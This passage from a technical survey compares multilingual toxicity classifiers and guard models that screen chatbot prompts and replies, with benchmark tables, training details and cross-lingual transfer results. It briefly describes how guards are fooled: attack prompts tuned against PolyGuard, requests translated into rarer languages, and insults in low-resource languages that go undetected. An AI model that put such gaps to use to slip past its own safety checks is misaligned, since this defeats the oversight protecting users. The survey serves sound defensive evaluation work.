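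- **Training:** binary cross-entropy loss, three epochs (passes through the data), batches of eight texts and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.
- **Text length:** 128 tokens, with longer texts cut off.

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. It is small here because large changes could erase what the encoder learned in pretraining. For the same reason, three epochs are often enough, and with many more the model might memorise the training texts.

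If the classifier scored a rewritten comment above 0.5, the comment was rewritten again. This improved some outputs but also produced empty phrases such as "Please be kind", regardless of the original comment. The researchers report scores for the rewrites but not for the classifier alone, so the recipe is a starting point, and the classifier's accuracy is unknown.

### Balancing the training data

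The TextDetox data is about half toxic, but data from ordinary traffic is mostly harmless. If 50 of 1,000 training texts are toxic, a classifier can achieve a low average loss by giving everything a low score. Class weighting counters this by multiplying the loss on toxic texts by a constant k:

loss = −[k · y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With a weight of k = 19 on each toxic text, the 50 toxic texts count for as much as the 950 harmless ones. The scores then no longer estimate the probability that a text is toxic. For example, if 5% of texts of a certain kind are toxic, the score that minimises the weighted loss is 19 × 0.05 / (19 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.5. Developers who change the weights therefore have to choose the threshold again.

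Training data also needs balancing across languages. If a team has 90,000 English texts and 1,000 Hausa ones and samples them in proportion, only 1.1% of the training examples will be Hausa. Equal sampling would repeat each Hausa text 90 times for every pass through the English. A common compromise is to sample in proportion to the square root of the counts, which raises the Hausa share to 9.5%. Every such choice favours some languages over others. XLM-R's pretraining involved the same trade-off, between English and French on one side and Swahili and Urdu on the other.

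The mix of labels within each language also matters. If 80% of the Hausa texts were toxic but only 10% of the English ones, the classifier could lower its loss by treating Hausa itself as a sign of toxicity.

Testing on a random 10% of the training data won't reliably reveal any of this, because that 10% has the same sources, translations and labelling errors as the other 90%. The final test should use texts that speakers of the language wrote and labelled, preferably from a different source or a later period. The team should set these texts aside before training and remove near-copies of them from the training data.

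### UnityAI-Guard: six Indian languages

Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025), in *UNITYAI-GUARD*, trained classifiers on 567,651 texts in Hindi, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Punjabi and Tamil, and tested them on 30,000 more that native speakers had checked. They report an average F1 of 84.23%. Each language has its own classifier, because a word that is neutral in one can be offensive in another. For instance, some North Indian surnames may look like abuse to speakers of South Indian languages.

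The number of languages differs between versions. In a March 2025 preprint, Beniwal and colleagues covered seven, with 888,127 training and 35,000 test texts. The published version leaves out Gujarati, on which all three of their models had scored at least 99%. So high a score suggests that something other than toxicity gave the answer away, such as toxic and harmless texts coming from different sources. Both versions give the same average of 84.23%, but it fits only the six languages. These are the F1 scores by language:

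| Language | mBERT | Llama 3.2 1B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Telugu | 87.9 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Marathi | 85.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Urdu | 81.9 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Punjabi | 79.4 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Tamil | 81.8 | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| Average | 83.1 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

The headline figure matches the result for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The published text still gives an average of 86.96% for Aya, the largest of the three models, but that average includes Gujarati. On the six languages, Aya beats the small encoder by only 1.8 points, and the encoder did better in Telugu and Tamil.

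The labels leave some doubt about what the classifiers learned. The researchers used native speakers' judgements, but they also automatically labelled any text containing certain words as toxic. A classifier could do well on those texts by learning the list of words. Half the test texts are toxic, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic, where precision would be much lower.

### LionGuard 2: a small classifier on ready-made vectors

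Fine-tuning changes the whole encoder. Training only the layers on top takes less compute. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used this method for Singapore, with a commercial OpenAI embedding model that turns any text into 3,072 numbers. The trained layers have 0.85 million parameters and take up 3.2 megabytes.

The classifier gives an overall safe-or-unsafe score and separate scores for six types of harm. Some types have two levels of severity, such as discriminatory remarks and hate speech, and the score for the more serious level can never exceed the score for the milder one.

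The training set has only 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models labelled the texts, and the team had checked these models against six people. Local text made the biggest difference, since training on the Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone and 81.5% for both together. Machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments made the results worse, so the team left them out.

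Retraining the classifier takes about a minute on an ordinary processor, whereas fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU in a pilot experiment. The two models were about equal on the team's own test (82.9% against 82.1%), but Llama Guard did better on the Singlish part of RabakBench (89.8% against 85.8%).

The final LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% on RabakBench in Singlish and 66.6% in Tamil, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 64.0% and 7.4%. The benchmark somewhat favours LionGuard 2, because a team with some of the same members built it using the same categories and labelling method. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored far below the roughly 87% that flagging everything would give.

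For LionGuard 2, the choice of embedding model mattered more than the size of the classifier. Replacing OpenAI's model with one of Cohere's reduced Tamil F1 to 3.8%. The method's main drawback is that it depends on an outside company, which has to receive every text. If that company changes its model, the team has to retrain and test again. The Singapore government nonetheless uses LionGuard 2 on its AI Guardian platform.

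### OmniGuard: reading the chatbot's own vectors

A chatbot already turns every prompt into vectors to answer it, and a classifier can reuse those vectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, does this with a linear layer and a sigmoid while the model writes its reply. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a 12.6-million-parameter classifier on the vectors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifier reached an F1 of 82.7% on a test of harmful replies, close to the 84.4% scored by WildGuard, a much larger guard model.

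Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, applied the idea to many languages. They first looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B whose vectors depend least on language, using a measure they call the U-Score:

U-Score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

A layer's U-Score is the average similarity between its vectors for sentences and their translations, minus the average similarity for unrelated sentences. For example, if English sentences and their Thai translations have an average similarity of 0.8, and unrelated sentences 0.3, the U-Score is 0.5. Layer 57 had the highest U-Score. The researchers translated 2,800 English prompts into 52 languages and 20 ciphers, then trained a small network on layer 57's vectors for half of these. Across four toxicity tests, the network averaged 73.4% accuracy with layer 57's vectors, compared with 59.1%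 with the last layer's.

OmniGuard averaged 86.4% across six multilingual tests, ahead of PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, at 83.2%. But four of the tests seem to contain almost only harmful prompts, since a guard model that flagged almost nothing scored below 8% on each, so a classifier that flagged everything would probably score close to 100% on them. The other two tests, which use Thai tweets and Ukrainian comments, include many harmless texts and are specifically about toxicity. OmniGuard scored 68.7% on the Thai test and 73.1% on the Ukrainian one, where PolyGuard scored higher.

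Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones are a particular problem for this method. Balani and Panda trained linear classifiers on Qwen2.5's vectors for English prompts and tested them on translations. AUC was at least 0.97 in all nine other languages when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. When they were worded like harmful ones, AUC stayed at 0.99 in Spanish but fell to 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and to 0.56, little better than guessing, in Amharic.

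Poor translation explains at most part of this, since the Vietnamese translations were about as accurate as the Telugu ones and Vietnamese kept an AUC of 0.98. Fine splitting by the tokeniser cannot be the whole reason either, because Qwen2.5 splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, and Hindi kept an AUC of 0.93. OmniGuard might do better because it uses a larger model and trains on many languages, but it would need the same kind of test.

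### Size, speed and cost

The trained part of each system is small, but some depend on a much larger model.

| System | Parameters trained | Reported speed | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDetox recipe | 135 million | about 20 minutes per language on a data-centre GPU | nothing |
| Byte model, small | 102 million | 45 ms per request under heavy load | nothing |
| LionGuard 2 | 0.85 million | about 300 tokens per second | an embedding service |
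| OmniGuard | about 4 million | 0.04 s for a set of 520 prompts | the chatbot's internal vectors |

These speeds were measured on different machines and texts, so they can't be ranked. LionGuard 2 spends nearly all its time waiting for the embeddings. OmniGuard's figure excludes the 70-billion-parameter model's running time, which is fair if that model is answering the prompt anyway. On the same prompts, the fastest separate guard model took 4.85 seconds and Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds. OmniGuard works only for developers who can read the chatbot's internal vectors, which rules out anyone using a closed model through an API.

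In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) timed encoders and larger guard models in the same set-up, on texts of 1,024 tokens. Their multilingual encoder took 13 milliseconds per text, while the large guard models took 91 to 309. The gap in throughput was narrower, with the encoder handling 124 texts per second (about 10.7 million a day) and the best 8-billion-parameter model handling 65, because it can process many texts at once. The encoder's short delay is a clear advantage in live chat, but for sorting an archive overnight, using the encoder saves only about half the machine time.

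The encoder was also less accurate than PolyGuard, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.91 on a multilingual test of harmful prompts, although PolyGuard was trained on data from the same project as the test. Stepanov and Smechov, who work for two AI companies, built the encoder, so they had no reason to understate its results.

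## Guard models that judge prompts and replies

The larger models in Stepanov and Smechov's comparison were guard models, which output a verdict instead of a chat reply. They are slower than encoders but can read a whole conversation, name the kind of harm and, in some cases, apply rules supplied with the text.

### How a language model gives a verdict

The input to a guard model combines instructions, a list of harms or a written policy, and the text to check. The output has a fixed format so that a program can read it. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a chip company's report, describes a guard that answers in three lines. The table shows that format with an invented conversation.

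| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Classify the last message, using the categories below |
| Categories | Violence, weapons, illegal acts, self-harm, hate and so on |
| Conversation | A user asks who should be kept out of the residents' meeting, and the chatbot answers, "Anyone who goes to that mosque." |
| Output | Safety: Unsafe; Categories: Hate; Refusal: No |

Like any language model, the guard gives every possible next token a probability. When it reaches the word after "Safety:", developers can read the probabilities of the labels and turn them into a score:

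score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.3, the score is 0.67. The operator can then set a threshold, as with an encoder.

Developers fine-tune the model on many such inputs, each followed by the correct output, often without changing all the weights. PolyGuard's developers used low-rank adapters, which leave each large weight matrix unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two adapter matrices with an inner dimension of 16 contain 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million.

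### Why replies are harder to judge than comments

Guard models usually read the prompt as well as the reply, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on the question. For example, the reply "Anyone who goes to that mosque" would be harmless if the user had asked who might have the imam's phone number.

A classifier that relies on abusive words will wrongly flag refusals that repeat them, such as "I won't write that your neighbours are vermin". This probably happened with the Singlish model that refused almost every unsafe prompt. Several guards therefore label refusals separately from harm. Both labels are needed because a chatbot can insult the user while declining a request, or answer a hateful question harmlessly by correcting its premise.

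Reading the prompt can also lead a guard to flag a harmless reply. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on harmless replies from XSTest, a benchmark built around safe prompts that sound dangerous. PolyGuard flagged 22% of these replies, while the largest generative Qwen3Guard flagged 2% and the English guard WildGuard 0.4%. PolyGuard may have reacted to alarming words in the prompts, but the figures alone don't show the cause.

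### PolyGuard: 17 languages, mostly by translation

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, put together 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages: English, ten other European languages, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. About 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix, an English dataset of prompts and replies, and from machine translations of it. The other 0.43 million come from two collections of real conversations with chatbots.

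The team used the open translation model TowerInstruct for the languages it supports and NLLB for the rest. For PolyGuardPrompts, a separate test set of 29,000 examples, they used GPT-4o, which they expected to translate more faithfully. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) report in *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety benchmark, that the translation model refused some prompts and that these refusals are included among the Arabic test set's 754 harmful prompts. A guard that correctly classified such a refusal as harmless would be marked wrong.

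Labelling was also mostly automatic. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the English texts, and a larger Llama model settled their disagreements using WildGuardMix's existing labels. The larger model tended to find harm, so harms are more frequent in the final labels than in those from either of the first two models. The team copied the final labels to the translations. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, since Llama Guard 3 did poorly outside English.

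The real conversations changed the mix of harms as well as the style. Non-violent crime and hate were the two most common categories in the WildGuardMix examples, while sex crimes and sexual content were the most common in the real conversations. Training a guard only on the translations would have given it far fewer examples of what some users ask for.

Three people checked each of 50 examples in every language except English. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdicts on the English text and its translation almost always matched (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94), which suggests that translation rarely changed the label. But the same people judged both versions, so some may have repeated their first answer. The annotators agreed with each other much less (0.46), so many of the labels are open to dispute in any language.

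PolyGuard gives three main outputs: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It also names the categories of any harm it finds. Kumar and colleagues trained three versions and report these F1 scores on PolyGuardPrompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 | 74.1 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard, Ministral 8B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 84.5 |
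| PolyGuard, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 83.8 | 66.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.0 | 65.7 | not available |
| DuoGuard | 62.6 | 38.0 | not available |

The smallest version scores only 3 points lower than the 7B model on prompts, but 7 points lower on replies. PolyGuard has an advantage over the other guards here because its training and test examples come from the same English dataset.

The 7B model's lead was smaller on tests from other sources. It averaged 74.9 across RTP-LX and three other benchmarks, against 70.5 for the best existing guard, Aegis-Defensive. On the RTP-LX prompts in languages other than English, the 7B model, Aegis-Defensive and Google's moderation service all scored 83.2, while Perspective API scored 82.0. The 7B model therefore did little better on this toxicity test than an ordinary toxicity classifier. Perspective API fell far behind on dangerous requests, which it was never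 meant to detect.

Llama Guard 3 scored only 44.9 on the same RTP-LX prompts. In a separate test, it detected 10% of toxic Ukrainian comments and 12% of toxic Thai tweets, while Aegis-Defensive detected 63% and 67%. Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard use the same list of harms, which includes hate speech but not ordinary insults. Since PolyGuard detected far more of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, the training examples seem to matter more than the names of the categories.

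### HaloGuard: matched pairs in 46 languages

PolyGuard's developers started with existing texts and labelled them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes the reverse approach, in which a language model generates examples based on written policies. The method follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but Astroware released the weights of both its models, which have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

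HaloGuard's "constitution" contains 46 policies, 29 describing harmful material and 17 describing harmless material. These divide into 2,940 subcategories, compared with the 9 to 14 categories of earlier open guards. The finer division lets the developers see which kinds of request the 1.26 million examples cover and generate more examples where the guard fails.

For every harmful subcategory, the developers also generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the purpose. For example, the counterpart of "How do I read my girlfriend's messages without her noticing?" might be "How can I tell whether my boyfriend is reading my messages without my noticing?" Both contain "messages" and "noticing", so the guard has to learn to tell them apart by what the user wants. A second group of ordinary harmless prompts teaches the guard not to flag everyday requests.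 Neuwinger and colleagues use similar pairs in their templates to train the chatbot itself.

A guard's training data needs both harmful and harmless examples in each language. Attackers sometimes translate a dangerous request into a less common language to get past a chatbot's safeguards, so developers may add many harmful translations to train the guard to recognise this. If they add no harmless ones, the guard can learn to treat Swahili, for example, as a sign of harm and flag a Swahili speaker's request for a recipe. HaloGuard's developers therefore included all 46 languages in both the harmful and the harmless examples.

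Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller model had an F1 of 90.9, flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.0 and lowered the false positive rate to 3.5%. The small model beat guards with up to 27 billion parameters, which is good evidence that careful data can make up for size. (The developers' review of the remaining errors put most of the apparent misses down to wrong benchmark labels.)

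The seven benchmarks are in English, so these averages don't show whether balancing the languages worked. A direct test would compare models trained with and without balanced data, measuring their false positive rates on the same harmless prompts in all 46 languages. HaloGuard 1.0 judges only prompts, so an operator would need another guard for replies, including abusive replies to harmless prompts.

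### BabelGuard and eleven other guards

*BabelSafe* offers the broadest multilingual comparison of guard models. It also introduces two guards, trained on the benchmark's training set and 25,000 examples each from PolyGuard's data and Nvidia's CultureGuard-based data. BabelGuard-1.5B answers only "safe" or "unsafe". BabelGuard-7B can also take a policy as input, and it names the broken rule and explains its verdict in English.

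The test has four kinds of text. Seed prompts break a rule fairly directly, and each has a harmless version that differs only slightly. Refined prompts present the same aims as professional or bureaucratic requests. Attack prompts add text designed to fool a guard. The replies are deliberately close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the safe ones steer away from the harm without openly refusing.

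The table gives recall first and the false positive rate second.

| Guard | Seed prompts | Refined prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | 83% / 13% | 57% / 5% | 21% / 0% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 59% / 16% | 14% / 0% | 9% / 0% |
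| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |

Most guards missed nearly all the refined prompts and replies, but they would not necessarily miss the same share of abuse. BabelSafe's rules come from AI regulation, and many concern how companies run AI systems. For example, a request for help skipping a required human review can count as unsafe, but guards with fixed lists of harms have no category for it. The researchers gave BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each text, but did not give it to the other guards.

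BabelGuard's training examples also shared the test's rules and templates, though not its texts. The attack prompts put PolyGuard at a particular disadvantage because the researchers had tuned them against its smallest version. The 7B PolyGuard caught 8% of the attacks, while BabelGuard-7B caught 92%.

Five language models labelled the dataset, and the researchers kept a label only when at least four agreed. Even people found the replies hard to judge. When ten speakers of each language labelled a sample, their individual answers matched the dataset's labels for 88% of seed prompts but only 73% of replies.

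*BabelSafe* reports scores by language only for BabelGuard-7B, and only as F1. The scores hardly vary between languages, ranging from 0.95 to 0.99 for seed prompts, from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Brazilian Portuguese for refined prompts, and from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish for replies. The type of text therefore affected this guard far more than the language did. But all 13 languages and regional varieties have plenty of written text, and the guard had training examples in each. Nearly half the guard models in the AfriGuard tests did little better than guessing in African languages.

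### How the main guard models differ

*BabelSafe* also tested the guards on six existing multilingual benchmarks. These tests gave the guards no rules, which is closer to how most guards work but may put gpt-oss-safeguard at a disadvantage. The average below covers all six benchmarks, and the times are per text on the same type of data-centre GPU.

| Guard | Distinctive feature | F1 on RTP-LX prompts | Average F1 | Seconds per text |
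|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | Names the broken rule and explains | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Labels refusals as well as harm | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Uses CultureGuard's adapted data | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Reasons from a policy in its input | 0.80 | 0.71 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Has a "controversial" label | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
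| Llama Guard 4 12B | Reads images as well as text | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The top three models score almost the same on toxic prompts alone. BabelGuard's higher average comes from its scores on other kinds of harm, and some of it comes from training on data related to the PolyGuard and Nvidia tests. Without that data, its average fell to 0.79. These scores can't be compared with those from other papers. PolyGuard has an F1 of 0.96 on RTP-LX here but 0.83 in its own paper, perhaps because the researchers converted the ratings into harmful and harmless labels differently.

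Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", is for text whose harm depends on context, audience or local rules. A forum for adults might treat such text as safe, while a children's service might block it or send it for review. Operators can make this choice without retraining the guard, but the label can also inflate the guard's test scores. Manohararajah and Thangarasa counted "controversial" as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better score, whereas an operator has to decide before knowing the correct answers.

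With that advantage, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 88.3 on prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, while Llama Guard 4 averaged 56.3. Llama Guard 4 did better on harmless prompts that sound harmful. It flagged 11% of a set of a thousand especially difficult ones, compared with 82% for Qwen3Guard. Everyday prompts are much easier, so these rates don't predict how many ordinary requests either guard would block. Llama Guard 4's low false positive rate is also less impressive because it misses so many harmful prompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa were promoting their own guard, which flagged 7% of the difficult set, but they ran all the models on the same texts.

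### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

Most chatbots display a reply as they generate it. If a guard model checks only the finished reply, the user may have read abusive text before it is deleted. Holding back the whole reply until the check is complete avoids this but makes the user wait a long time. Checking the reply in chunks is a compromise. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software uses chunks of 200 tokens by default, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. Larger chunks require fewer checks but make the user wait longer for the first words.

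Qwen3Guard's streaming version checks every token. According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, the developers added two small classifiers to a Qwen3 language model, one for the safety label and one for the category. At each token of a reply, these classifiers use only the text up to that point. The guard doesn't have to write out a verdict, but it is still a second large model running alongside the chatbot.

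PGuard, from Alibaba, avoids the second model by using the chatbot's own internal vectors, as OmniGuard does for prompts. At each token, it adds together the vectors from three layers, with weights that depend on the token. A small classifier turns the result into a score for each of 29 kinds of harm, while the chatbot's parameters stay the same.

Its simplest version scores each token's vector separately. Another keeps running averages of the earlier vectors:

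m(t) = α · h(t) + (1 − α) · m(t − 1)

Here h(t) is the vector at token t, m(t) is the running average, and α sets how quickly the weight of earlier vectors decays. With α = 0.095, a vector's weight falls to about 37% of its original value after ten tokens. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of α to combine the last few words with a longer stretch of the reply. A third version uses a small recurrent network that learns which information to keep.

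To train PGuard, Lin and colleagues labelled segments of text and applied each label near the end of its segment. A single label for the whole reply would not show where the harm begins, and labelling every token would be expensive and often meaningless.

Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text and 92% within the first fifth. PGuard also processes the prompt, so an early flag may reflect a suspicious request more than what the chatbot has written so far. Stopping the reply at that point would be a mistake if the chatbot was about to refuse.

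### Stopping early with less context

A reply that begins "The leaflet calls these families parasites" could go on to endorse the leaflet or to explain why it is false. Stopping the reply at "parasites" would protect the user from an endorsement, but it would also block a useful explanation. Waiting another 30 tokens would probably show which it was doing, but the user would see those tokens unless the system held them back.

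Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a guard checks a 500-token reply every ten tokens, and each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. Real errors cluster in the same replies, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a threshold that works for one check per reply may be too low for fifty.

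Requiring several high scores in a row reduces such errors, and memory makes scores steadier. After flagging a reply, PGuard's versions with running averages kept the risk score above 0.5 for at least 50 consecutive tokens in about 93% of cases, compared with 60–69% for the versions without memory. On English replies, with Qwen3.5-9B as the chatbot, average F1 was 0.80 without memory, 0.83 with running averages and 0.86 with the recurrent network.

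Memory helped less with multilingual toxicity. On RTP-LX replies in 12 languages, a version of PGuard without memory had the best score of any guard, 0.90. Insults are often short, so a guard may need less context to detect them than to detect fraud.

Streaming didn't consistently reduce accuracy for Qwen3Guard either. In the same tests, its streaming version scored lower than the whole-reply version on English replies (0.83 against 0.87), about the same on PolyGuardPrompts replies (0.77 against 0.78) and higher on RTP-LX replies (0.86 against 0.79). Early checks for abuse therefore look less risky than we would expect from the general argument about context.

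The choice between the two systems depends partly on whether the operator has access to the chatbot's internal vectors, which PGuard needs. PGuard must also be retrained for every model, even a closely related one. It reduced the chatbot's output speed by less than 3%, while running a separate large guard raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the chatbot alone. But PGuard was less accurate than Qwen3Guard on multilingual prompts, with an F1 of at most 0.84 against 0.87 on PolyGuardPrompts. Lin and colleagues suggest using PGuard on everything and sending only flagged text to a stronger guard. This removes false alarms, but harmful text that PGuard fails to flag is not checked again.

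### Fixed lists and policies supplied at use

Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard learn their categories during training. Everyone who uses such a guard gets roughly the same definition of hate, which developers can test before release. An operator with different rules has to ignore some categories, retrain the model or add another classifier. The Singapore guidelines, for example, differ by classing derogatory remarks about sexuality as insults.

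With gpt-oss-safeguard or BabelGuard-7B, the operator can write such a rule into the input and change it the same day. To find out whether the guard uses such rules, *BabelSafe* left a random 10% of the rules, and all related examples, out of the first stage of BabelGuard's training. It then tested the guard on texts about the omitted rules, with and without the text of the rule.

| Type of text | Recall without the rule | Recall with it | False positive rate without | False positive rate with |
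|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 65% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Refined prompts | 56% | 72% | 6% | 4% |
| Replies | 27% | 42% | 1% | 0% |

Supplying the rule both raised recall and lowered false positives, which moving a threshold can't do. The guard must therefore have learned, at least to some extent, to apply a written rule. For rules it had seen in training, supplying the text made less difference, raising recall on refined prompts from 92% to 97%.

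The unfamiliar rules came from the same regulations as the familiar ones, so a completely new policy may be harder. Each text also came with the one rule relevant to it, whereas an operator rarely knows in advance which rule a message might break. When the researchers supplied three to six candidate rules at once, F1 stayed at 0.96 for seed prompts and 0.89 for refined ones, but a platform's full policy can run to hundreds of rules.

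Reading and reasoning about a policy also takes time. In the same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard took 13 seconds per text, too long to check a live chat. BabelGuard-7B took 1.5 seconds, partly because it generates several tokens in parallel. A fixed-list guard or an encoder is better for checking every message, and a policy-reading guard is better for doubtful cases and rules that change often.

A policy supplied to a guard model can correct its definition of abuse, but it can't make the model understand a language. If the policy forbids insults based on caste, the model still has to recognise when a surname is being used as such an insult. Operators can list a few of these expressions in the policy. Recognising the rest depends on what the model learned from text in that language, or on what transfers from other languages.

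## Transfer to languages without training data

Most languages have no labelled examples of abuse. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found that the largest public catalogue of hate speech datasets covered only 25 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Developers can still use zero-shot transfer, in which they train a classifier on labelled examples from other languages and then run it on the target language. In few-shot transfer, they also train it on labelled examples in the target language, typically between ten and a few hundred.

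### What the languages have to share

Like alignment training, a toxicity classifier transfers to a new language only if the model represents insults in that language much as it represents similar insults in the training language. An encoder pretrained on little text in the new language could assign an insult almost any vector, and the classifier's score would then be a poor measure of toxicity.

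Shared vocabulary helps transfer, because names of groups and borrowed swear words often split into the same subwords in several languages. It isn't essential, since some of the best transfer researchers have measured is from Urdu to Hindi, which use different scripts.

Annotators in both languages also need to agree on what counts as abuse. The definition used for one Persian dataset lists political beliefs and appearance among the grounds for hate, while the one used for a Malay dataset lists neither. An insult to a political party's supporters could therefore be labelled hateful in one dataset and harmless in the other, and no encoder can remove that disagreement.

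### Swearing mistaken for hatred of women

Zero-shot transfer can fail on everyday words. In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) fine-tuned the encoder mBERT on posts in English, Spanish and Italian, using separate datasets for hate against immigrants and hate against women. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

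| Training data | Italian, immigrants | Italian, women | Spanish, immigrants | Spanish, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 78 | 81 | 63 | 84 |
| English only | 59 | 45 | 63 | 55 |
| Both other languages | 71 | 44 | 66 | 60 |

Swearing caused much of the failure on hate against women. Italians say *porca puttana*, literally "pig whore", much as English speakers say "bloody hell". In one harmless tweet, the writer uses it while asking how anyone could break a washing machine. The literal meaning led a classifier trained on English and Spanish to mark the tweet as hateful. Of 294 Italian test tweets with such expressions, the zero-shot classifier labelled 9 correctly, while the one trained on Italian labelled 291 correctly. For 627 Spanish tweets containing *puta* ("whore"), which can also express surprise, the figures were 365 and 514.

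When Nozza removed these expressions from the data, the English-trained classifier's score on Italian rose from 45 to 66, still well below 81, so the expressions were not the only problem. They were far more common in these tests than in ordinary traffic, appearing in 29% of the Italian tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, partly because the datasets' creators searched for such keywords.

Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, repeated the experiment with datasets of equal size and new random splits. Transfer now also failed for some hate against immigrants. XLM-R scored 83 on the Spanish posts about immigrants after training on Spanish, but only 52 after training on English. The apparent contrast between the two targets was therefore partly due to the original datasets.

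Further training on informal language helped. XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on about 200 million unlabelled tweets, raised the English-to-Italian score for hate against women from 50 to 61. Montariol and colleagues also trained XLM-R to recognise names and positive or negative sentiment in all three languages. This raised the average zero-shot score by 2.5 points for hate against immigrants but lowered it by 4.7 for hate against women, which a classifier cannot identify from negative sentiment alone.

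### Fourteen languages tested against each other

With only three languages, it is hard to tell which pairs transfer well. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on hate speech data in each of 14 languages, then tested every copy on all 14, which gave 196 scores. They capped most training sets at about 9,000 texts, half of them hateful, so that English would not do better just because it had more data. Several languages had fewer texts, and Persian had only 2,060.

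For most languages, training on data in the same language gave the best score. When the training and test languages differed, scores ranged from 85, for training on Urdu and testing on Hindi, to below 40. Training on Chinese and testing on Arabic gave 38. Half the Arabic test texts are hateful, so random guessing would score about 50 and giving every text the same label would score 33. The Chinese-trained model therefore probably gave nearly all of them the same label.

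The researchers found five clusters whose members transferred better to each other than to outsiders:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

Turkish belongs to none of them. Bokaei and colleagues then trained models on three mixtures: all the data from the 14 languages, 2,000 texts from each language, and the data from a single cluster. These are the macro-F1 scores for seven of the languages and the average for all 14.

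| Test language | One source language | All data pooled | Equal samples | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Average of 14 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Pooling all the data improved scores for English and Spanish but lowered them by 16 points each for Persian and Malay. Equal sampling recovered only 3 of those points for Persian and 1 for Malay, so differences in dataset size can explain only a little of the drop. Conflicting labels or conflicting uses of similar words may explain more.

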